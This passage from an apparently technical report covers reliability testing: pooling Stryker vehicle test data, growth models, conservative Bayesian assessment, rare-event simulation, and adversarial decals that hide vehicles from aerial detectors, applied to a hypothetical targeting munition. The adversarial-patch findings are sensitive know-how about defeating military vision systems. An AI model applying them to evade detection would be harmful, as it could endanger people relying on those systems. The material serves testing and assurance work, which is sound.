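A hierarchical model estimates the difference between test phases from the data, so the analyst does not have to pick a weight. The best-documented defence example is the Stryker, a family of wheeled armoured vehicles that share a chassis. The US Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between system aborts (failures that put a vehicle out of service). *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues) gives the 2003 test data for eight variants, some of which appear below.

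| Variant | Aborts in development | Aborts in operational test | Miles per abort from operational data alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 39 in 61,623 miles | 35 in 29,982 miles | 857 (616 to 1,230) |
| Engineer squad | 35 in 25,095 miles | 13 in 3,771 miles | 290 (170 to 545) |
| Commander's | 11 in 24,160 miles | 1 in 8,494 miles | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) |
| Medical evacuation | Not tested | 0 in 1,967 miles | At least 657 |
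| All eight | 131 in 192,793 miles | 68 in 66,749 miles | 982 (774 to 1,264) |

The 8,494-mile figure for the commander's vehicle is based on a single abort, and none of the six vehicles tested had travelled 2,000 miles. The same variant had averaged under 2,200 miles in development, and the Army had made no major changes to it since.

Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, link the variants and the phases. Each variant i has its own failure rate λᵢ in development. All these rates come from one common distribution, whose shape the data help to determine, so a variant with few miles borrows information from the others. One further number, η, describes how much worse every variant does in operational testing:

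Operational failure rate of variant i = λᵢ ÷ η, where η is between 0 and 1

This gives an estimate even for the medical vehicle, which never broke down. Fronczyk and colleagues report narrower intervals for the variants with few operational failures.

Across the fleet, the distance between aborts fell by a third, from 1,472 miles in development testing to 982 in operational testing, so η is about 0.67. A rough calculation treats this value as exact, so that the commander's vehicle's development miles count as about 16,100 operational miles. Adding the vehicle's actual operational miles gives 12 aborts in 24,600 miles, or one per 2,050, with a 95% interval from about 1,170 to 3,970. The interval narrows from 334,000 miles wide to 2,800, almost entirely because the implausibly high upper limit comes down. The lower limit, which decides whether the vehicle meets its requirement, falls from 1,525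 miles to 1,170, so the added data slightly weaken the case for this variant even though they make the estimate more believable.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that all variants share one η. The engineer vehicle's distance between aborts fell by 60% between the phases, while that of the commander's vehicle apparently rose fourfold. With so few failures, chance could explain much of the difference, but the data also cannot confirm a shared η. The model also rules out any improvement between the phases.

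The National Academies advised the Pentagon in 1998, in 2004 and again in a 2015 report on reliability growth to pool data from different test phases, according to Fronczyk and colleagues, who found that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon still used only the last phase. In the 2004 report, on the Stryker, the Academies cautioned that pooling is often straightforward for questions such as whether the vehicle fits in a C-130 transport aircraft, since every successful loading is valid evidence, but that measures of combat effectiveness typically depend on the situation. Misidentification also depends on the situation, so the munition's buyer has less reason to pool phases than a buyer of truck engines.

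### Reliability growth models

The Stryker's design barely changed between the phases in those data. More often, engineers fix faults as testing reveals them, and a reliability growth model describes how the failure rate falls as they do. The engineer J. T. Duane noticed in the 1960s that the cumulative number of failures, plotted against test time on logarithmic scales, tends to follow a straight line. In symbols:

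Expected failures by time t = λtᵝ

Current failure rate = λβtᵝ⁻¹

If β is below 1, the failure rate is falling. The Crow–AMSAA model, named after Larry Crow and the Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, adds the assumption that failures arrive at random at this changing rate. Analysts can then estimate β from n failures at times tᵢ in a test of length T:

β = n ÷ [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

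Suppose the munition's battery and release gear fail 20 times in 1,000 hours of testing, with faults fixed during the test, and β is 0.6. The average over the whole test is 50 hours between failures, but the current mean time between failures is 50 ÷ 0.6, or 83 hours. If the trend continues, it will reach 145 hours after 4,000 hours of testing.

Programmes rely heavily on this process. Testing in 2003 exposed many faults in the Stryker's Mobile Gun System, especially in its ammunition-handling machinery. Tananko describes a redesign followed by further rounds of testing and fixing under a growth plan. According to Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues (2015), the test plan for the vehicle replacing the Humvee required 160,000 miles of reliability testing from the vendors.

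The Bayesian version in *Improving Reliability Estimates* tracks each kind of fault separately. If a fault causes failures at rate λ in the first phase, then:

Rate in the second phase = λ(1 − ρ₁)

Rate in the third phase = λ(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)

Each ρ is the effectiveness of a round of fixes, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. In an invented example with four vehicles and 26 kinds of fault, the average distance between failures rose from about 50 miles to 60 and then to 90. A conventional analysis of the same data found reliability growth in only two of the four vehicles. The Bayesian analysis found it in all four, partly because no ρ can be negative and the model therefore allows only growth. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge this and say analysts could drop the assumption.

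### Why growth models suit hardware better than retrained networks

The assumption is reasonable for an ammunition feed. A stronger spring may not prevent every jam, but it will rarely make the brakes fail, so engineers can reduce one fault's failure rate without affecting the others. Retraining, however, can add new errors while removing old ones. Suppose the classifier misidentifies crane trucks in 0.2 of every 1,000 encounters and fuel tankers in 0.3. If retraining removes 80% of the crane-truck errors, a growth model predicts a total of 0.34 errors per 1,000 encounters. But if the new version also misidentifies horse trailers in 0.8 of every 1,000 encounters, the true total is 1.14, which is over the limit.

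Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They fitted growth models to 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's cars. They consider the models' forecasts useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety, because a forecast would not reflect a harmful update until the next failure. They would accept a trend as a source of prior belief only if its earlier high-confidence forecasts had proved accurate.

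### Conservative Bayesian inference

All the methods so far need a complete prior distribution. An engineer may have good grounds for being 80% sure that a failure rate is below some figure, but rarely for choosing the distribution's exact shape. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao applied to correlated trials, needs only a few partial beliefs, such as that 80% confidence. The assessor reports the result from the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

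Zhao and colleagues' assessor states two beliefs about a car's fatality rate per mile:

- With probability θ, the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The rate is certainly no lower than some floor, because causes such as a burst tyre would remain even if the software were perfect.

The assessor wants to know the chance that the rate is below a limit p, which is less strict than the goal. The worst prior turns out to have just two points. After a failure-free test, it puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal, where a good car is as likely as possible to have failed by now. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit, where a bad car is as likely as possible to have survived. After n failure-free miles, Bayes' theorem gives:

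Lowest chance that the limit is met = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The limit in the study is the American human rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An earlier study by RAND, a research organization, used the classical formula and found that showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the limit takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million such miles to be 95% sure that it meets the limit, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

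For the munition, with a limit of 1 in 1,000, a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a required chance of 90%, the same formula gives:

| Initial belief that the classifier meets its goal | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4,881 |
| 50% | 2,441 |
| 80% | 901 |
| 90% | 0 |

The same figure, 2,441, appeared in Wald's sequential test, which compares the same two failure rates. After 800 failure-free encounters, the assessor reaches 90% confidence only if they were at least 81% confident before testing. No amount of testing can support a limit stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how much better than the goal the classifier might be.

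Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the number of encounters required. The worst prior then moves the good classifiers from the goal down to the floor, where a failure would be almost impossible, so the failure is strong evidence that this classifier is bad. If the munition's assessor starts 80% sure and sets the floor at 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement from 901 encounters to about 7,700. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, the requirement rises to about 5,500. The floor has little effect until a failure occurs, so an assessor could easily choose it carelessly.

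In Zhao and colleagues' example with one death, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles requires 3.9 billion miles under the conservative method, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same study extends the method to an updated car. The assessor adds a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has just completed the 69 million miles it needed. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further testing. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

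The last figure, which looks paradoxical, arises because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met its goal but has only the weaker comparison to support the new one. More evidence about the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. In the worst case, the old version's failure-free record means that it was exceptionally good and that the update made it worse. For the munition, measuring how often two versions of the classifier disagree gives testers a firmer basis for carrying evidence over than a stated φ does.

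### How much work a smooth prior does

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, generalize the search for the worst prior. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. Among the priors that match these probabilities, the worst gives the software the lowest chance of handling its next m demands without a failure. It again puts each interval's probability at a single point, which is usually one end of the interval and is otherwise found by solving an equation.

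For a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, the uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands. A conservative assessor specifies only the probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. All three match the uniform prior, but this assessor requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 demands.

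Salako and Muhammad also recall Littlewood and Wright's 1997 result that, after a failure and a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the test from zero. Under the uniform prior, a restart requires 4,602 further demands, while keeping the record requires at least 4,627. Keeping the record is cautious only if the repair did no harm, which the supplier of a retrained classifier cannot assume.

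A worst-case prior is also the worst case for only one question. The prior that minimizes the chance that the failure rate meets a limit differs from the one that maximizes the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives overly optimistic answers.

### Failure logs that leave out the type of failure

Missing detail in the data can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). Some logs record only that a failure happened, not which type.

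Their assessor starts out 90% sure that the total failure probability is at most 1.09 in 10 billion, and sets a floor of 1 in 10¹⁵ for the probability of each failure type. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the failure type. If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more failure-free decisions to return to 95% confidence when the log omits the type, and about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many, when the log records it. If the assessor can justify a floor only for the total and not for each type, no number of failure-free decisions is enough.

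Knowing the failure's type makes the conservative answer worse because it allows a more damaging explanation. Suppose the failure was a false positive. A sceptic could have believed beforehand that good monitors rarely fail and that nearly all their failures are misses. On that belief, this failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log does not record the type, the sceptic cannot make this argument, so the conservative answer is more favourable even though the assessor knows less.

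The warning is sound, but the size of the gap depends on extreme assumptions, including a floor about 100,000 times lower than the target, so the factor of a thousand should not be applied to other systems. An assessor with an incomplete log can stay cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures into types and using the lowest. For the munition, it takes almost no effort during a test to record whether each error was a truck declared a launcher or the reverse, but this information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

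### Whether priors let a supplier buy confidence

Frequentist statisticians judge a test by how often it would give wrong answers if repeated, and many of them distrust priors in acceptance decisions. In the table above, a supplier who persuades the assessor to start at 80% instead of 50% needs 1,540 fewer encounters, and one who reaches 90% need not test at all. With full weight on the development data, the probability that the munition's classifier meets its limit is 98% before the first operational encounter. If the classifier then failed once in 800 operational encounters, which is worse than the permitted rate, that probability would still be 96%.

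Bayesians reply that an analyst who leaves out 5,000 development encounters is choosing to give them a weight of zero. Few people believe that weight is right, and the extra trials needed to replace the evidence take money and time. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, which tries several such methods on the Stryker, presents Bayesian inference as a way to express assumptions mathematically. Stating assumptions explicitly at least lets others challenge them.

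The disagreement depends on whether the development encounters resemble operational ones. If they were a random sample of operational encounters, a classifier exactly at the limit would have only a 4% chance of failing at most once in 5,000 of them, and about a 2% chance of doing that and also completing the 800 operational encounters without a failure. The combined evidence would then be stronger than the original zero-failure test. If the supplier chose the development encounters because they were easy, they offer the buyer no protection, and the same classifier would pass the operational test 45% of the time.

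Statisticians have not settled how to strike the balance. Wilson and Fronczyk's *Bayesian Reliability* lists combining information across tests, and using it to size the next one, among the open research problems. A buyer can limit the damage from a bad prior by also capping the consumer's risk in the operational test alone. With a cap of 20%, the classifier would have to complete 1,609 operational encounters without a failure, however good its development record. That is about 700 fewer than the zero-failure test requires and about twice the 800 in the example.

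## Estimating rare failures by simulation and importance sampling

Even with an excellent development record, the munition's supplier might have to stage 1,609 operational encounters. A computer can simulate millions of encounters, and testers can choose which ones to run. They can then estimate failure rates far too low to measure on a test range, but the estimates apply to the simulator.

### The cost of plain simulation

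Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws scenarios at random from the operational profile and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the estimate from N runs has a standard error of √[p(1 − p) ÷ N]. When p is small, this is a fraction 1/√(Np) of the rate itself. The number of runs needed for a relative error of ε is therefore:

N ≈ 1 ÷ (pε²)

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. A hardware-in-the-loop laboratory that runs 480 engagements a day would need about 570 years to complete them. Demonstrating with 90% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes only 2.3 million runs, provided none of them fails.

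### Sampling the dangerous conditions more often

In importance sampling, testers run failure-prone scenarios more often than they occur in use, then correct for having done so. Let Pr(x) be the probability of scenario x in use, Q(x) the probability with which testers sample it, and e(x) the chance that the classifier errs on it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

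p = sum of e(x) × Pr(x) = sum of e(x) × [Pr(x) ÷ Q(x)] × Q(x)

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from Q. Testers can therefore estimate p by giving each failed run the weight Pr(x) ÷ Q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by the number of runs. The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives some chance to every scenario that can fail, but its precision depends on the choice of Q:

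Variance of the estimate = (1/N) × [sum of e(x) × Pr(x)² ÷ Q(x) − p²]

The variance is large if some failures are common in use but rare in the sample.

The classifier described earlier fails on 5% of trucks under tarpaulins, which make up 1% of encounters, and on 0.01% of all other vehicles. Plain simulation needs about 167,000 runs to estimate its overall failure rate to within 10%. If half of the sampled encounters involve these trucks, the number falls to 57,000. The best share is about 18%, which reduces it to 41,000. This share follows from a rule in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which is to sample each condition in proportion to its true frequency times the square root of its failure rate. Sampling half from the trucks is worse because it leaves too few runs for the other vehicles, which cause a sixth of the failures.

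The saving can be much larger when failures are extreme values of a known quantity. Suppose the classifier fails only when sensor noise, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds a threshold γ of 4.753. The chance of this is 1 in a million. If testers move the centre of the sampling distribution to γ, about half of the runs fail. Each failure at noise level x then has the weight e^(−γx + γ²/2), which is about 1 in 81,000 at the threshold and smaller beyond it. The number of runs for a relative error ε is:

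N = [e^(γ²) × T(2γ) ÷ T(γ)² − 1] ÷ ε²

Here T(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For a 10% error, this gives about 540 runs instead of 100 million, a 185,000-fold speed-up. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same method needs about 350 runs instead of 100,000, a 290-fold speed-up. A claimed speed-up therefore means little unless the failure rate is also given.

### Cross-entropy and splitting

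Testers rarely know where the failures are, so they have to search for them. Two common methods use a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as how close the classifier's launcher score for a truck came to the threshold. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling distribution in rounds:

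1. Run scenarios drawn from the current distribution, starting with the operational profile, and score each run.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, for instance the worst 1%. If more than that fail outright, select all the failures.
3. Weight the selected runs by Pr(x) ÷ Q(x) and fit a new sampling distribution to them.
4. Repeat until failures are common, then fix the distribution and estimate the failure rate from fresh runs.

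In the noise example, the worst 1% of first-round runs have noise above 2.33, averaging 2.67, so the second round is centred there. About 2% of the second-round runs fail. Fitting to those failures moves the centre to 4.95, close to the ideal.

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. A chance of 1 in a million, for instance, is six successive chances of 1 in 10. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply it as follows:

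1. Draw, say, 10,000 inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Keep the tenth that came closest to failure, and make the lowest score among them the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then alter each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that takes it below the level, and choose the steps so that inputs above the level keep their natural frequencies.
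4. Repeat until the level reaches failure, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in a billion takes nine rounds instead of six, so it needs about 50% more runs, whereas plain simulation would need 1,000 times as many. The random steps have to spread the copies out enough, or most of the 10,000 inputs will be near-duplicates of a few survivors.

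### Experiments on driving, balancing and image classification

O'Kelly and colleagues tested driving software on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a California motorway. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers in traffic videos drove the five other cars. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives results, with standard errors, for software that relied mainly on lidar, a laser sensor.

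| Method | Runs in the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs, strict threshold | Dangerous events per million runs, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |

For the same number of runs, importance sampling reduced the standard error by about a third at the strict threshold. But the search for a good sampling distribution had already used 500,000 runs, which the table omits. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, so importance sampling was less precise for the same total number of runs on this software. The settings carried over to a second, camera-based system, where a search of 20,000 runs produced a sampler that found up to 18 times as many dangerous events as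 plain simulation. At the looser threshold, the cross-entropy estimate is 19%, or 2.5 standard errors, below the estimate from the long plain simulation. The gap could be due to chance, or to the sampler generating too few of some kinds of dangerous events.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures, using the record of earlier, weaker versions of the same software, which failed more often. Their method therefore does not need a score for near misses. They tested it on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 attempts.

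| Task | Plain simulation | With the failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash of the car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Find one fall of the humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the car's crash rate | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's fall rate | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

(The first two rows are medians for five versions of each controller. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.) Finding a failure is much easier than estimating the failure rate, because a search has to find only one weakness, while an estimate has to account for all of them. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million plain runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid, which is better evidence than the sampler's own error bar. The munition's testers could train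 a similar predictor on older versions of the classifier, but it would help little if retraining had introduced new kinds of error.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved which of 500 rules about its behaviour the network could break, a total of 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain simulation with 10 billion samples missed eight. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain simulation.

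They also applied splitting to image classifiers, the largest with about 2 million parameters, and its estimates agreed with those from plain simulation wherever failures were common enough to compare. They estimated the share of slightly altered copies of one image that the network misclassifies, with every small change to the pixels equally likely. This share is different from a failure rate over encounters. Dong and colleagues later built on this measure in their reliability model.

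The largest claimed speed-up is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the training data left out long stretches of predictable driving and kept dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The team also tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to supply the traffic.

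Long simulations are hard for importance sampling because the weights for each changed choice are multiplied together. If a sampler changes 100 independent choices by other drivers, and each change raises the average squared weight by 10%, the average squared weight for the whole simulation grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports that importance sampling can be severely inefficient in complex scenarios for this kind of reason, and that many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. Limiting the changes to a few dangerous moments should help, because fewer weights are multiplied.

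### The failure region that the sampler misses

Suppose the classifier in the noise example also fails when the noise falls below −4. Its true failure rate is then about 1 in 31,000. Testers who know only about the upper threshold will still sample around 4.753, where the chance that a run falls below −4 is about one in a billion billion. Their 540 runs will give an estimate of about 1 in a million, which is 33 times too low, with a standard error of 10%.

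The estimate is still right on average, but only because a run below −4, which is almost impossible, would have a weight in the tens of trillions. Until such a run occurs, the measured variance stays small. Running the test ten times longer would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result and shows that it affects standard methods. In one test with two failure regions, a simple cross-entropy sampler found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its stated error was mostly under 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two peaks instead of one did well, but testers would have to know how many peaks to allow. In another test, failures lay in every direction around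 a five-dimensional ball, and samplers with up to 75 peaks still underestimated the rate.

### Upper bounds

Missed failure regions make estimates too low, so one remedy is to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead. Arief and colleagues assume that if a scenario causes a failure, every scenario at least as extreme in all respects does too. Under this assumption, a safe run means that all milder scenarios are also safe. Their method treats all remaining scenarios as possible failures, uses a neural network to draw a smoother boundary around them, and samples near the most likely points in each part of that region. Gaps in the search therefore raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

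They tried this on a simulated car following another that brakes and accelerates at random. By their account, 1,000 runs lasting about 400 seconds would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, whereas plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The assumption is reasonable there, because harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely. It is much less plausible for the munition. Thickening fog might first cause misidentifications and then make the classifier return no decision. Vehicle shapes also have no order from mild to extreme.

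In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) propose calculating the outer boundary from the network itself. Their algorithm uses abstract interpretation, which tracks whole ranges of inputs through a program at once, to find a region that contains every violation. It then uses importance sampling to estimate how much of that region actually fails. The method doesn't assume that failures get worse in one direction, but similar calculations become difficult for large networks.

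Testers can also check for missed regions with plain simulation. If 2.3 million random runs produce no failures outside the regions already found, testers can be 90% confident that such failures occur at a rate below one in a million runs. This takes far more than 540 runs, but about 40 times fewer than estimating the failure rate by plain simulation alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain simulation alongside their estimator for a related reason. If the plain runs produce several failures, testers use the estimate from those runs, so at worst they do twice the work.

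### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that answers millions of questions a day can produce dangerous answers too rare to appear in an evaluation of a few thousand questions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of methods for estimating how often small models produce a particular rare word or word fragment. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the output more likely, while the other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

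Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to the scale of deployment. They measure each question's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour does not occur in the test, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest is 1 in 100 million among 100 questions, 1 in 10 million among 1,000, and 1 in a million among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest among 10 million questions would be about 1 in 1,000.

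The munition's testers could similarly extrapolate from the highest launcher scores civilian vehicles receive. Both forecasts depend on the worst inputs in use being more extreme versions of those in the sample. If the sample lacks a new kind of vehicle that gets high scores for a different reason, the forecast will be biased, just as importance sampling is biased when it misses a region.

### From the simulator to the real world

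All these estimates are failure rates in a simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is meaningful only if their model of traffic, which they built from videos of one stretch of road, is accurate. For the munition, scenes must occur as often in the simulator as they would in war, and the classifier must respond to an artificial truck as it would to a real one. Importance sampling does not correct for a simulator that fails these conditions, so running it 100 million times would give a precise but wrong estimate.

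Engineers validate a simulator by staging encounters on a test range, reproducing them in the simulator and comparing the results. If testers draw the staged encounters at random from the operational profile, the bound given earlier for a retrained classifier also applies. The real failure rate is then at most the simulated rate plus d, the share of encounters in which the classifier's real and simulated outputs differ.

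Suppose the simulated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. To show that the real rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers must show that the disagreement rate d is below 9 in 10,000. At 90% confidence, this takes 2,558 staged encounters without a disagreement. Without a simulator, they could show that the real rate is below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence with 2,302 staged encounters and no failures.

Comparing the classifier's scores instead of its answers takes fewer encounters, because scores can reveal small differences even when every answer is right. But Seif and colleagues note that test data for AI systems are scarce, especially early in development, and random encounters seldom include the rare conditions in which the classifier fails. If it fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 staged encounters will include no failures. The comparison would then show that the simulator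 is accurate for ordinary vehicles in ordinary weather, and engineers would have to assume that it is equally accurate where the classifier fails.

Testers can reduce this problem by staging the conditions that the simulator identifies as dangerous. Suppose it predicts that the classifier will misidentify 5% of trucks in thick dust. In 400 real encounters with trucks in such dust, testers should see about 20 failures, give or take four or five. If they see 40, the simulator clearly underestimates the failure rate, and if they see none, it overestimates the rate.

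This finds simulated failures that are not real, or that are more common than predicted, but it is poor at finding real failures that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator renders dust as an even haze, it will never show the classifier mistaking a truck half hidden by a dense plume for a launcher. Testers would find that error only if their staged dust, or a large enough random sample of real encounters, happened to include such plumes.

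## Failures that an opponent causes on purpose

Thick dust and strange loads occur by chance, so testers can estimate how often they will cause errors. But an enemy can deliberately create the conditions in which the classifier fails. The enemy might hide launchers, build decoys that use up munitions, or make civilian trucks look like launchers so that the munition kills civilians.

### Why random trials do not limit deliberate failures

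Suppose the classifier labels a truck as a launcher whenever a certain pattern appears on its roof, and only one truck in a billion has that pattern by accident. The chance that the pattern appears in 2,302 random encounters is about 1 in 430,000. A classifier with this fault can pass the test, and it meets the 1-in-1,000 limit for random encounters. But an opponent who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck in a district. Natural changes in conditions can also make a fault more common, but only by accident.

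Let c be the share of encounters that an opponent contests, a the share of those attacks that succeed, and p the failure rate in all other encounters. Then:

Overall failure rate = (1 − c) × p + c × a

If the opponent contests 10% of encounters and 30% of the attacks succeed, the overall failure rate is 3.09% when p is 1 in 1,000 and 3.00% when p is 1 in a million. A thousandfold cut in the classifier's failure rate on random encounters therefore lowers the overall rate by only 0.09 percentage points. To keep the overall rate within 1 in 1,000 when p is 1 in 10,000, the munition's buyer would need the attack success rate, a, to be at most 0.91%. Showing that at 90% confidence takes 252 attacked encounters without a successful attack.

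The buyer cannot measure c in advance, because the opponent chooses it. An opponent with a working attack would probably use it as widely as possible, and if c reaches 100%, the overall failure rate equals a. A requirement should therefore limit the value of a directly and name the attacks it covers.

### Three error rates

Testers could measure the classifier's errors in three ways. As before, e(x) is 1 if the classifier errs on input x and 0 otherwise.

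| Error rate | Definition | What trials can show |
|---|---|---|
| On random inputs | Average of e(x) over the operational profile | An upper limit |
| Under one specified attack | Average of e(A(x)), where A(x) is the input after the attack has changed it | An upper limit for that attack only |
| Under the worst input within a stated limit | Share of inputs x for which at least one permitted change causes an error | A lower limit, unless a proof covers the changes that nobody tried |

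Testers can use the binomial model to bound the error rate under a specified attack if they fix the attack in advance and apply it to randomly drawn encounters. The worst-case rate is harder to bound because failing to find a harmful change does not show that none exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

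Testing a single attack can greatly underestimate the worst-case error rate. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated decals on vehicles in overhead images. A single decal design hid the vehicle in 42% of 24 images. When they fitted a separate decal to each image, with the same size, position and colour restrictions, it worked in all 24. An opponent could not do this in the field, because the decal must be made before the picture is taken. Still, testing only the shared decal would have given less than half the true worst-case error rate for those images.

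### Experiments with printed patterns

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimized by computer to make a network err. The aerial experiments below mostly concern patches that hide vehicles. If a patch hid a launcher from the munition, the miss would count against the 80% detection requirement, not the stricter limit on misidentifying civilian vehicles.

Shrestha and colleagues found that their decal's effect depended heavily on distance. The table shows how often the decal kept one network from detecting vehicles in simulated views from almost directly overhead.

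| Height of the camera | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

Across all heights, the attack success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Against a munition that dives at its target, a patch may therefore start to work only in the last seconds of flight. Captive-carry flights would miss this effect because the aircraft has to stay higher.

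The network in the table labels every pixel of an image. Detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, were much harder to fool. The optimized decal hid vehicles from four detectors in 3–7% of cases, and a plain decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of those successes. Another network, which takes a written description of what to look for, missed about a third of vehicles with a plain decal. An opponent would care whether a plain decal is enough, because it costs less than an optimized one, but the munition's buyer should count misses caused by either as failures.

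Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances corresponding to heights of up to 49 metres. The decal never hid the vehicle from a detector in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit on its success rate is 13.3% at 95% confidence. But the pairs came from only seven poses, and counting each pose as one trial raises the limit to 35%. A decal that works 5% of the time, a typical rate for the simulated detectors, would have a 34% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The decal's only success came at closer range, in a pair that the researchers had excluded because it fell outside the simulated heights.

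*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports stronger effects on full-size cars, filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Printed patches reduced the detector's average confidence score to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. Patches on the ground around a car lowered the score more than roof patches in digital tests, but roof patches worked better on the street, so testers who relied on the digital results would have prepared for the less effective attack.

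Those scores are not failure rates, because whether the detector misses a car also depends on its threshold. If a patch cuts a car's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the detector misses the car at a threshold of 0.5 but still finds it at 0.25. The more than 7,000 frames show only three cars, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. The paper's table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the field data may not be new.

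### The case that such attacks are overrated

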